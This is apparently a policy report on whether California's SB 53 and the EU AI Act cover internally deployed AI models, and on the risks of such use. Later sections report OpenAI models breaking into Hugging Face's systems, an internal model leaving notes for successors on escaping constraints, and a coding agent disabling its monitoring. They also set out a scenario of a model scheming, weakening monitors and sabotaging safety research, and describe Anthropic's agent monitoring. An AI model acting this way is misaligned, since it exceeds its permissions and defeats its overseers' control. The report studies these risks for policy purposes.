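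Google released Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced on 2 September as a limited access programme for governments and trusted partners. Argon went first to selected cybersecurity partners, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google vets the organisations, restricts access to approved teams and bars partners from reselling or sharing it. Paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were to get access later, but Google had not set a date for public release when it announced the model.

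Google's stated reasons for early access suggest both use and evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes it as a way to help governments, healthcare providers and other important defenders protect their systems, which is work they do for themselves. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google also plans to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before expanding access. Neither reason is a legal position on SB 53. The access is deployment if its main purpose is to help recipients protect their systems, but the exception may apply if the main purpose is to improve Argon's safeguards through testers' feedback.

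The order of access and disclosure is also harder to establish for Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's published cards, lists Argon's as updated on 13 October, 13 days after Google announced the model. The index gives only one date for each card, so the first version may have appeared on 30 September or later. OpenAI's card for Astra has a log that lists the original publication date and later changes. If Fairwind access counts as deployment, whether Argon's card could have served as a transparency report on time depends on the card's original publication date.

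## Whether the EU AI Act reaches models that are never sold

Duties under American state laws depend on whether a third party can use a model, while those under the European Union's AI Act depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market or put an AI system into service. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of what it has built, which SB 53's definition of "deploy" leaves out, but the Act uses that phrase only for AI systems. The duties aimed at the most capable models begin when a company places a general-purpose AI model on the market, and it is unsettled whether a company can do that without supplying the model to anyone.

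*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against reading the Act as covering internal deployment. Pistillo concludes that it covers most internal deployment, though he still calls the question open. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

### Models, systems and the two triggers

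A model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, tools and permission to act on other software. A coding agent, for example, is a system because it combines a model with access to the developer's code and the ability to run programs.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models because legislators added the rules for models late. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. A system for screening job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, since one model could underlie thousands of applications. Member states and the European Parliament added duties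 for them in negotiations that ended in December 2023.

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market. Making available means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, paid or free. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, covers AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market.

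If the Act covered an internal coding agent only as a system, and the model inside it did not count as placed on the market, the developer would have very few duties. The strict rules for systems, which start only in December 2027, apply to high-risk uses. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, these include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, but writing code and running experiments are not on the list. The duties to test for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity apply instead to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones.

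### Four readings that cover internal use

Pistillo finds four ways to bring an internal system within Article 2(1). Each needs some link to the Union.

| Basis | Internal use it could cover | Link to the Union |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service, Article 2(1)(a) | A developer gives its own staff an AI system | The developer uses the system in the Union |
| Placing a system on the market, Article 2(1)(a) | A developer makes a system available for its own business | The system is available for use on the Union market |
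| Being a deployer, Article 2(1)(b) | A developer or its staff use the system | The user is established or located in the Union |
| Producing output, Article 2(1)(c) | A foreign developer runs the system abroad and shares the results | Someone uses the output in the Union |

The first reading is the most direct because it relies on the words "own use". On this reading, a developer that opens an internal system to its staff has supplied the system for its own use. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making available, as in other EU product laws. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users work for the developer. The reading also covers a foreign company that uses the system in the Union, for example by giving access to engineers in a Dublin office.

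It is harder to argue that a company places a system on the market by using it. Pistillo relies partly on the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business context. He also cites a 2023 regulation in which "in the course of a commercial activity" includes use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". But he doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", and it would remove most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service" in the Act. The Blue Guide also supports the opposite view. EDANA explains that making a product available in the guide's sense involves at least two persons, and a company that keeps a system for itself has supplied nobody else.

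The Act defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority". A European developer that uses its own system easily meets this definition, and the European staff of a foreign developer might too. But the duties on general-purpose models fall on their providers, so showing that a company is the deployer of a system does not settle what duties it has as the provider of the model.

Article 2(1)(c) would reach a developer that runs its system entirely outside Europe if the system's output is used in the Union. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company uses an internal system to automate AI research and sends the results to staff in the Union, who use them. "Output" includes content, recommendations and decisions, so research results seem to qualify. Pistillo's example does not extend to code in products sold in Europe, but a regulator might claim that such code is also output used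 there, which would bring almost any internal coding agent under the Act.

All four readings are still only arguments from the Act's text. Pistillo says it is unclear how "in the Union" and "on the Union market" will be interpreted. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his memorandum, also treats the Act's application to internal use as unresolved. None of the four readings would cover a developer that kept its staff, computers and results in California.

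### Whether the model inside the system counts

Even if the Act covers an internal system, the developer can object that Article 2(1)(a) applies to general-purpose models only once they are placed on the market. It can also cite Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The developer could argue that a model it never sells stays in that stage permanently and so never legally becomes a general-purpose model.

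Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, weakens this argument. It limits the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping, so a model that also handles a company's legal or personnel work would not qualify.

Pistillo's main answer relies on another sentence in the same recital, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when the provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. An internal model is of little use without tools and permissions, so the developer has to build it into a system. If giving staff that system counts as putting it into service, the developer has placed the model on the market without selling anything. The Act would then exclude only models that the developer had not built into a working system.

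He adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable. This argument has some force, but he concedes that lighter treatment of general-purpose models may be consistent with the rest of the Act, since some lawyers see the obligations on providers of these models as a light version of those for systems.

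### The exemption for internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exemption. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" if:

- a company uses its own model "for purely internal processes";
- those processes "are not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties"; and
- individuals' rights are unaffected.

The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption applies even when the developer has built the model into a system. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but does not address how it affects his integration argument. That is a serious omission, because a developer could accept every step of his argument and still claim the exemption.

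Whether the exemption protects a developer depends on what the model does. It does not cover a model that ranks staff for promotion, because the ranking affects people's rights. It also does not cover an unreleased model that ranks posts on a social network, because the ranking is part of a service to the public.

It is less certain whether a model used for coding is essential to the product. A company can say that its engineers would still write the product's software without the model, only more slowly. Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive shows that a model can be very useful, but not that it is essential. The model would be essential if the company could no longer maintain its product without it, but the recital gives no way to measure this dependence.

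The exemption most plausibly covers research on future models, because that work is furthest from any current customer. Critics also worry about this internal use most. A regulator might argue that a model capable of mass harm affects people's rights before any harm occurs, but the recital's wording fits actual effects more easily than risks.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give some support to the view that the Act covers internal use. They list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market, which Pistillo takes as confirmation that market placement can include a company's own use. Since Recital 97 exempts some internal processes, the example is best read as covering those that do not meet all of its conditions. On that reading, a company can place a model on the market without supplying it to anyone, but the example does not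 show that the Act covers a model used only for internal research.

Neither guidelines nor recitals can override the Act's articles. Pistillo himself cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot depart from it. A developer that dismisses the sentence on integration for this reason would also weaken its own exemption, which has no firmer basis. The articles alone would then decide the matter, and their ordinary meaning favours the developer.

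The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed the Act in July 2026, after the memorandum appeared. Mondaq dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, while Pistillo cites a 2025 version, so either the Commission has revised them or one of the dates is wrong.

### The two exceptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts any model or system specifically built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly to mean that the developer must have built the model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else, so a general model that also drafts emails does not qualify. Recital 25 separately mentions "product-oriented research", which he treats as a different activity outside the exemption.

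The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so he borrows the distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small in scale, controlled and not aimed at better products. His examples include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure. Making chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

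The analogy has limits, as he acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is plainly scientific, yet one paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson there had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is a better guide than scale, but it can change after the work is done. For example, an AI system might find a new way for models to learn, and the company might then use it to build its next product.

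A developer could take its definition of scientific research from data protection law instead of chemicals law. A recital of the General Data Protection Regulation interprets the term broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Pistillo mentions the recital only in footnotes. If the Commission preferred that definition, much of a commercial laboratory's work on training methods could count as scientific, although a model with other uses would still fail the "sole purpose" condition.

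The phrase "AI systems or AI models" might also help developers. Pistillo leaves open the possibility that a system built solely for scientific research would be exempt even if it uses a general-purpose model that the company did not train for that purpose. Developers could then keep research tools outside the Act without training a separate model for each.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this covers research on a model but not research carried out by one, so a developer could not claim the exclusion for everything it does with an unreleased model. If engineers use one model to write training code for its successor, Article 2(8) exempts their work on the successor but not the older model once the company has put it to regular use. Recital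 25 supports this reading because it preserves the Act's duties for any system that a company puts into service as a result of such research.

This distinction is hard to apply when a company uses a model while still training it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Pistillo accepts that the exclusion might cover planning, initial training and later refinement, or only some of these stages. A developer would have reason to describe its model as unfinished for as long as it could.

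### What a developer would owe

According to Uuk, every provider of a covered general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have fewer duties unless the model carries systemic risk. For a model used only inside the company, the duty to inform other companies would have little effect. The training summary would be more of a problem, since publishing it could reveal that the model exists.

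Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. It requires them to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before they place it on the market. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so if the Act covers an internal model, a signatory must evaluate it for that ability.

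Pistillo warns against treating these early duties as proof that the Act covers internal deployment. The duties determine when a provider must assess a covered model, but they don't settle whether the Act covers a model the company will never sell. For a model heading for release, however, the duty to assess risk applies during the months of internal use.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, learns the details through the Model Report, which the Code ties to placing the model on the market. In the report, the company must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. The office may therefore learn something about an unsold model from the report on a model that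 is on sale.

The meaning of market placement therefore affects when the AI Office receives this information. If only supply to others counts, the Model Report is tied to release or to early partner access. If Pistillo's integration argument is right and no exemption applies, the report is tied to when the developer puts the internal system into service. In the earlier example, where internal use began on 1 February and release followed on 1 September, the two dates could be seven months apart. In either case, the full report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

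### OpenAI's research model and enforcement since August 2026

The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. She starts from OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". She considers the question especially important for AI systems that could create new versions of themselves without human help, because companies often use such systems internally.

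OpenAI described the model as a research model, which gives it a possible defence. If the company used the model only for research, it could invoke Article 3(63), and perhaps Article 2(6) if it also built the model solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) as an exemption that does not cover work towards better commercial models. Recital 97's exemption is harder to claim, since a break-in at another company is not a purely internal process. OpenAI could reply that it was running an internal test, and that the exemption depends on how a company uses its model, not on what goes wrong.

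Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. They consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. The notification does not show that OpenAI accepts that the Act applies to its research model, because other models were involved and a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

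Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to require corrective measures, to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model from the market would achieve little if nobody outside the company had it, so corrective measures would be more useful for internal models.

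The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The safety requests concerned security, independent evaluation, the monitoring of models once they are on the market, and protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. Answers about protection could touch on unreleased models, since thieves may want them as much as released ones, but the monitoring questions apply only from release. A second group of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

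The office's work with the Code's signatories has also covered the period after release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office explained, at a meeting on 17 July, how data on a model's actual use could inform the assessment of systemic risk. The same reasoning would apply to use by a developer's own staff, but the measure discussed was for monitoring marketed models.

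According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office has relied mainly on informal talks with companies and plans to use formal powers where talks prove insufficient. The office and developers may therefore reach any understanding about internal models in private first. The Commission could get a clearer answer through a formal request under Article 91, which lets it demand documents showing compliance. If it asked about an unreleased model, a developer that thought the Act did not cover the model would have to explain why, and would risk a fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

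## The case for tying public disclosure to release

The trade associations that opposed SB 53 in 2025 complained mostly about how much developers would have to publish and said less about when. None of them published a full case for waiting until release, so the strongest version of that case has to draw on points they made for other purposes.

Until September 2025, the bill required large developers to publish their risk assessments of internal use. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length from two opposition letters, one from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the other from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups. Neither quoted passage mentions that duty, though it looks like an obvious target for opponents. The Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter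 of 21 August from a group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, doesn't mention it either.

Opponents did not directly address internal use until legislators had replaced publication with a confidential filing. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called reporting every three months "unnecessary". They also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the summaries from the state. Both objections would apply even if nobody proposed to publish anything.

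Two groups expressed preferences consistent with tying public disclosure to release. In July, the Chamber of Commerce coalition asked legislators to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on model cards, which companies usually publish at release. Anthropic, which supported the bill, endorsed public reports before deployment and confidential summaries about internal use. It argued that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

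### Exposure to the public

Release greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a model. Suppose one user in a million would try to do serious harm with it. The expected number of such people is 0.002 among 2,000 employees and 100 among 100 million customers. The real gap may be wider, because a company can vet its staff and dismiss them.

The Business Software Alliance says that the risk from a model depends on whether people use it to write recipes or to run critical infrastructure, and that businesses often have in-house experts and governance policies that individuals lack. The alliance was objecting to rules that cover models because of their size, but its reasoning also suggests that a developer's own staff are among the users best equipped to handle a dangerous model.

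Some of the evidence Californian legislators considered also concerns public access. The committee describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used several chatbots to explore whether non-specialists could create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. The committee does not compare them with students who had only a search engine, and naming a pathogen is much easier than making one. Still, the exercise shows how making a model available to ordinary users can create a risk.

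However, SB 53 covers more than misuse by customers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. The number of users matters most for the weapons risk. The other risks depend more on what the model can do and which systems it can reach, and it can often reach more systems inside the company.

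Researchers can discover even dangerous capabilities without releasing a system to the public. The committee cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated computer designs for 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents.

The committee's comparison with tobacco also supports both sides. Cigarettes harmed people who bought them, which is a reason to inform the public when a product goes on sale. But the tobacco companies concealed what they knew about the danger. The public's exposure to a product is a good reason to require a report by the date of release, but it does not show that the public has no use for earlier information.

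### A date that outsiders can check

Anyone can check the date of a public launch against the developer's transparency report, whereas internal use may begin gradually, with no clear first day.

The Business Software Alliance raised a similar problem with incident reports. It complained that a deadline running from "discovery" might start when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms one. The Chamber of Commerce coalition came closest to saying that internal use is hard to separate from research. It wrote in September that people in research and development may disagree about which actions constitute risk, though it was discussing whistleblower protections.

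Legislators also had reason to prefer an event that outsiders can check, such as release. The July text of SB 53 directed the Attorney General, when updating the definition of a large developer, to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the large developer". This provision concerned who must comply rather than when, but a start date that outsiders can't verify would make enforcement difficult in the same way.

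Other AI laws also commonly tie disclosure to release. According to a Senate floor analysis of SB 53, California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires documentation only for systems made publicly available to Californians. AB 2013 also excludes a developer's affiliates from "members of the public", so a company that builds a system only for itself and its affiliates does not have to provide documentation. SB 53 is unclear about how it treats affiliates.

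China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make a similar distinction. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering services to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer that used a model only for its own research would therefore not be covered, though other laws could still apply.

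These laws show that governments consider it workable to start disclosure duties at release, but they are weaker evidence that this approach suits catastrophic risk. AB 2013 concerns training data, and the Chinese measures deal largely with the content that services show the public. Neither was designed mainly for an internal AI agent that can launch training runs.

A law can also avoid the need to determine when internal use began by requiring reports on a regular schedule. Each of SB 53's quarterly summaries, for example, can cover whatever assessments the company made in the preceding months. But outsiders have no way to tell that a quarterly summary has left out a model, whereas they can prove that a transparency report was late. The argument from clarity is therefore strongest when it concerns enforcement.

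### Trade secrets and the existence of a model

The Chamber of Progress argued that detailed transparency reports would weaken a developer's competitive position in a fast-moving market. It warned that even the explanations SB 53 requires for redactions could reveal business strategy or weaknesses. The Chamber of Commerce coalition wanted companies to be able to redact other confidential or proprietary information, and in September it argued that the law should not require them to disclose such information at all.

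The association was attacking reports due at release, so its argument is not by itself a reason to prefer release over an earlier date. The power to redact also addresses much of the argument, because a company can withhold a training method or test details and still tell readers which risks it assessed and what it concluded. If it redacts anything, it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

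Redaction cannot hide a model's existence, however, if the law requires a separate public report for each model. At release, this does the developer almost no harm because it is announcing the model anyway. From a report published months earlier, competitors would learn that a new model was working and roughly when to expect it. In the earlier example of internal use from February and release in September, they would have had seven months' notice. They could have brought forward their own launches, tried to recruit the team or changed the direction of their research.

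Secrecy from competitors is the best commercial argument for waiting until release, though its value varies. OpenAI discussed GPT-6 Astra's possible cyber capabilities 27 days before the first announced outside use. It evidently decided that the benefits of speaking outweighed the disadvantage of alerting competitors. But OpenAI chose that date, and a company required to publish on the first day of internal use would not have that choice.

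The objection is also weaker against a public report that covers all of a company's internal models together. The report could describe the kinds of work the models do and their main safeguards without naming any model or giving a launch date. Readers would learn less about each model, and competitors might still infer something from a sudden change between reports, but the company would not have to announce every new model.

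### Security before the safeguards are finished

The Chamber of Commerce coalition compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. The Business Software Alliance warned that a published safety protocol could become "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". Both groups were criticising the general protocol that the bill required, including its description of how a company protects the weights of unreleased models.

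Their concern applies more strongly to a report on a particular unreleased model. Thieves would learn that a new model existed, perhaps before the company had finished securing it. If the report described a way to defeat the model's monitoring, an insider could try it before engineers had fixed the flaw. Waiting until release gives the company time to fix such problems.

Legislators accepted part of this argument. The July text required protocols to describe their contents "in specific detail", while the enacted law requires companies to describe how they "approach" each subject. The coalition welcomed the change. Companies must still describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, so California did not treat all information about the security of internal models as too dangerous to publish.

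The coalition also quoted advice from the state's expert report on frontier AI, which says developers can often publish general information about risks without undermining security, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can repair them. That advice supports withholding an unrepaired fault, but not the fact that a company uses models to write its security software or that it monitors their work.

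Confidential filing still carries a security risk, because a government office that holds summaries from several developers is an attractive target. The coalition warned that without "ironclad safeguards", the reporting duty could make people less safe. To reduce this risk, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect the summaries from unauthorised access and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The effectiveness of these protections depends on the office's security, and the damage from a leak would also depend on how much detail companies put in their summaries.

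### The burden on research

Developers change internal models much more often than they release new ones. If a company modified its main research model every week and made two public releases a year, it would file 52 reports a year under a duty to report every modification, four under a quarterly duty and two under a duty tied to release. Many of the weekly changes would not affect safety, and engineers might avoid useful experiments because of the paperwork.

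The Business Software Alliance gave an example of a trivial event that a broad trigger can catch. Under the August text, a company would have had to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. The alliance feared too many notifications and thought short deadlines would take staff away from making systems safe during an incident. Legislators later made unauthorised access reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, which excluded the clerical error along with some much more serious events.

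The state also has to read the reports. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its duties under the bill, according to the Senate analysis. That was before the September amendments moved most of the work to the Office of Emergency Services. The estimate covered investigations and enforcement as well as reviewing incident reports. It does not show what reports on internal use would cost, but the state would need more reviewers if each developer had to file dozens of them.

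These are good reasons to reject continuous reporting, but they are weaker arguments against SB 53's existing duty, which requires summaries only of assessments a developer has already made. The Chamber of Progress worried about startups, but only large developers must provide them. Anthropic told the committee that the bill's requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed.

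The Chamber of Commerce coalition also objected that a paperwork error might bring a $1 million fine, although that is the maximum and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Its point about time to correct mistakes was better. Amendments proposed in July would have given a company 30 days to correct a first minor violation without penalty, but the enacted law provides no such period.

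A duty to publish before internal use begins would delay research, because researchers could not work with the model until the report was out. A company can schedule a launch around a report more easily than it can schedule experiments whose results it does not yet know. Making the report due some weeks after internal use begins would avoid the delay, but readers would get the information later.

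### Compelled speech about unfinished work

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. The SB 53 opponents did not raise a First Amendment objection in the letters discussed here, though the Chamber of Progress complained of "forced transparency" and of the reputational risk from "speculative harms". xAI did raise one against AB 2013, in a lawsuit filed in December 2025. That law applies only at release, so tying disclosure to release does not prevent the objection.

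Tying a disclosure duty to release may make it easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court was lenient toward rules requiring advertisers to give factual, uncontroversial information about the terms on which they offer their services. A model's release date, supported languages and restrictions on use fit that description well. A prediction about whether an unfinished model could contribute to a catastrophe fits less well, because the company is not offering the model to anyone and experts may disagree about the prediction.

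In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found two of the state's reporting duties likely to be unconstitutional. The duty in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required companies to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Companies had to give those assessments to the Attorney General on request but did not have to publish them, so keeping reports confidential may not be enough to defeat a free-speech challenge.

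Both cases involved judgements about lawful expression, whereas a report that an internal coding agent disabled its monitoring describes a machine's behaviour, and a court might treat it more like an ordinary safety record. SB 53 also protects a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances, so an early assessment does not become unlawful merely because later tests contradict it. The free-speech objection therefore gives legislators more reason to ask for facts, such as a model's permissions and any incidents, than to postpone every disclosure until release.

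## The case for disclosure before release

Advocates of earlier disclosure argue that a model can do serious harm before it has any customers. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described two hypothetical ways this could happen. In one, a developer loses control of a model that is helping to build its successors. In the other, a company uses such a model to gain power without anyone outside noticing. Some of the steps in these scenarios have since happened, while others are still predictions.

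### A model that helps build its successors

The first scenario begins when a fault in training leaves a model misaligned. Developers may accidentally reward behaviour they don't want, or the model may behave well in training but differently in conditions that training did not cover.

Stix and colleagues add that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps. A model assigned to speed up research will get further with more computing power, and it can't finish if someone switches it off or changes its goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid interference, even if the goal is harmless. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The model also has a reason to scheme, because its developer can't stop actions that go unnoticed.

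In one example, a developer tells a model to improve AI research. The model makes training three times cheaper, so the developer gives it harder work and more resources. The model then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its goal. When it quietly gets around one of these obstacles, the research goes faster and training rewards the result, so the model learns to do it again. By then it may be writing much of the code for its successors. It could change how they are trained, weaken the monitoring or sabotage safety research that might expose it. Its faults could also pass from one model to the next.

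A model could sabotage research subtly by adjusting some numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Researchers would struggle to notice, because they don't know the right answer in advance. The article also cites a Reuters report that a model in use inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

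| Step in the scenario | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give models much of their research work | Observed | Anthropic and OpenAI report it |
| A model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend | Observed in crude forms | Controlled tests |
| A model tries to influence its successors | One reported case | The notes at OpenAI |
| A model gathers resources or sabotages research for months without detection | Argued | Hypothetical example |
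| The developer cannot regain control | Argued | Hypothetical example |

The notes are weak evidence for the later steps, because leaving instructions is much easier than changing a successor's training, and because someone found the notes. The scenario depends most on the model escaping detection for a long time, which is also the hardest step to test because a model that succeeded would leave little evidence.

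Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how difficult that would be. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 that month, though a blocked action may be an ordinary mistake rather than a sign of scheming. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50, or one in 2,000, to human staff. A scheming model would therefore have to get past several checks, though most are automated.

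### A company that gets ahead unnoticed

The second scenario can happen even if the model does exactly what its developer wants. A company uses its best model to speed up research, the research produces a better model, and the company uses that model for further research.

Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. They assume that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. If AI raised the yearly gain to ninefold, the developer would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3.

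They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but their example only requires doubling it. Efficiency gains multiply, so if an ordinary year brings a threefold gain, a ninefold gain in one year equals two ordinary years of progress (3 × 3). Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year.

Outsiders could miss this acceleration because it would come from better software. The company might not need new data centres, which are hard to hide, and no customers would be using the improved models. Governments would have less time to prepare for new capabilities, and the company's own staff would have less time to test each model before the next one replaced it.

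Stix and colleagues then consider what a company could do with such a lead. Governments might come to depend on its models for critical work, giving the company political influence that nobody had voted for. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers, with sole access to the best model, might use it to seize power. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom can refuse or warn others, but a small group might be enough if AI did much of the work.

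AI is speeding up research, but no one has observed the rest of this scenario. It requires the acceleration to continue, competitors to fall behind, and a lead in software to give a company power over institutions that have courts and armies. Stix and colleagues show how these things could happen, but not that they are likely.

Computing power may also limit the acceleration. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that computing power already constrains progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. A company that needed many more chips would be easier to notice, but it could also move existing computers from serving customers to research, which is harder to see from outside. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months, although that share could still be small if it started out tiny.

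### How much AI research AI already does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

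A newer measure covers research as well as code. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It either leads or collaborates with staff in more than 90% of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

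Anthropic has also tested how well its models do research. In one recurring test, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic compared the weak supervisor's own performance with that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of the gap the agents could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says its models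 still lag well behind people in choosing goals.

The effect on overall progress appears smaller. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In July, Anthropic had concluded in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

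These findings are compatible with the figures on code. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The team as a whole would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. OpenAI describes the same problem in its own research, where people spend more of their time on the tasks AI can't yet do as it takes over others. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but more experiments do not necessarily produce proportionally more progress.

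All these figures come from the companies. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. Its estimate that Mythos Preview raised productivity fourfold was the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* challenged earlier reports that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code in 2025.

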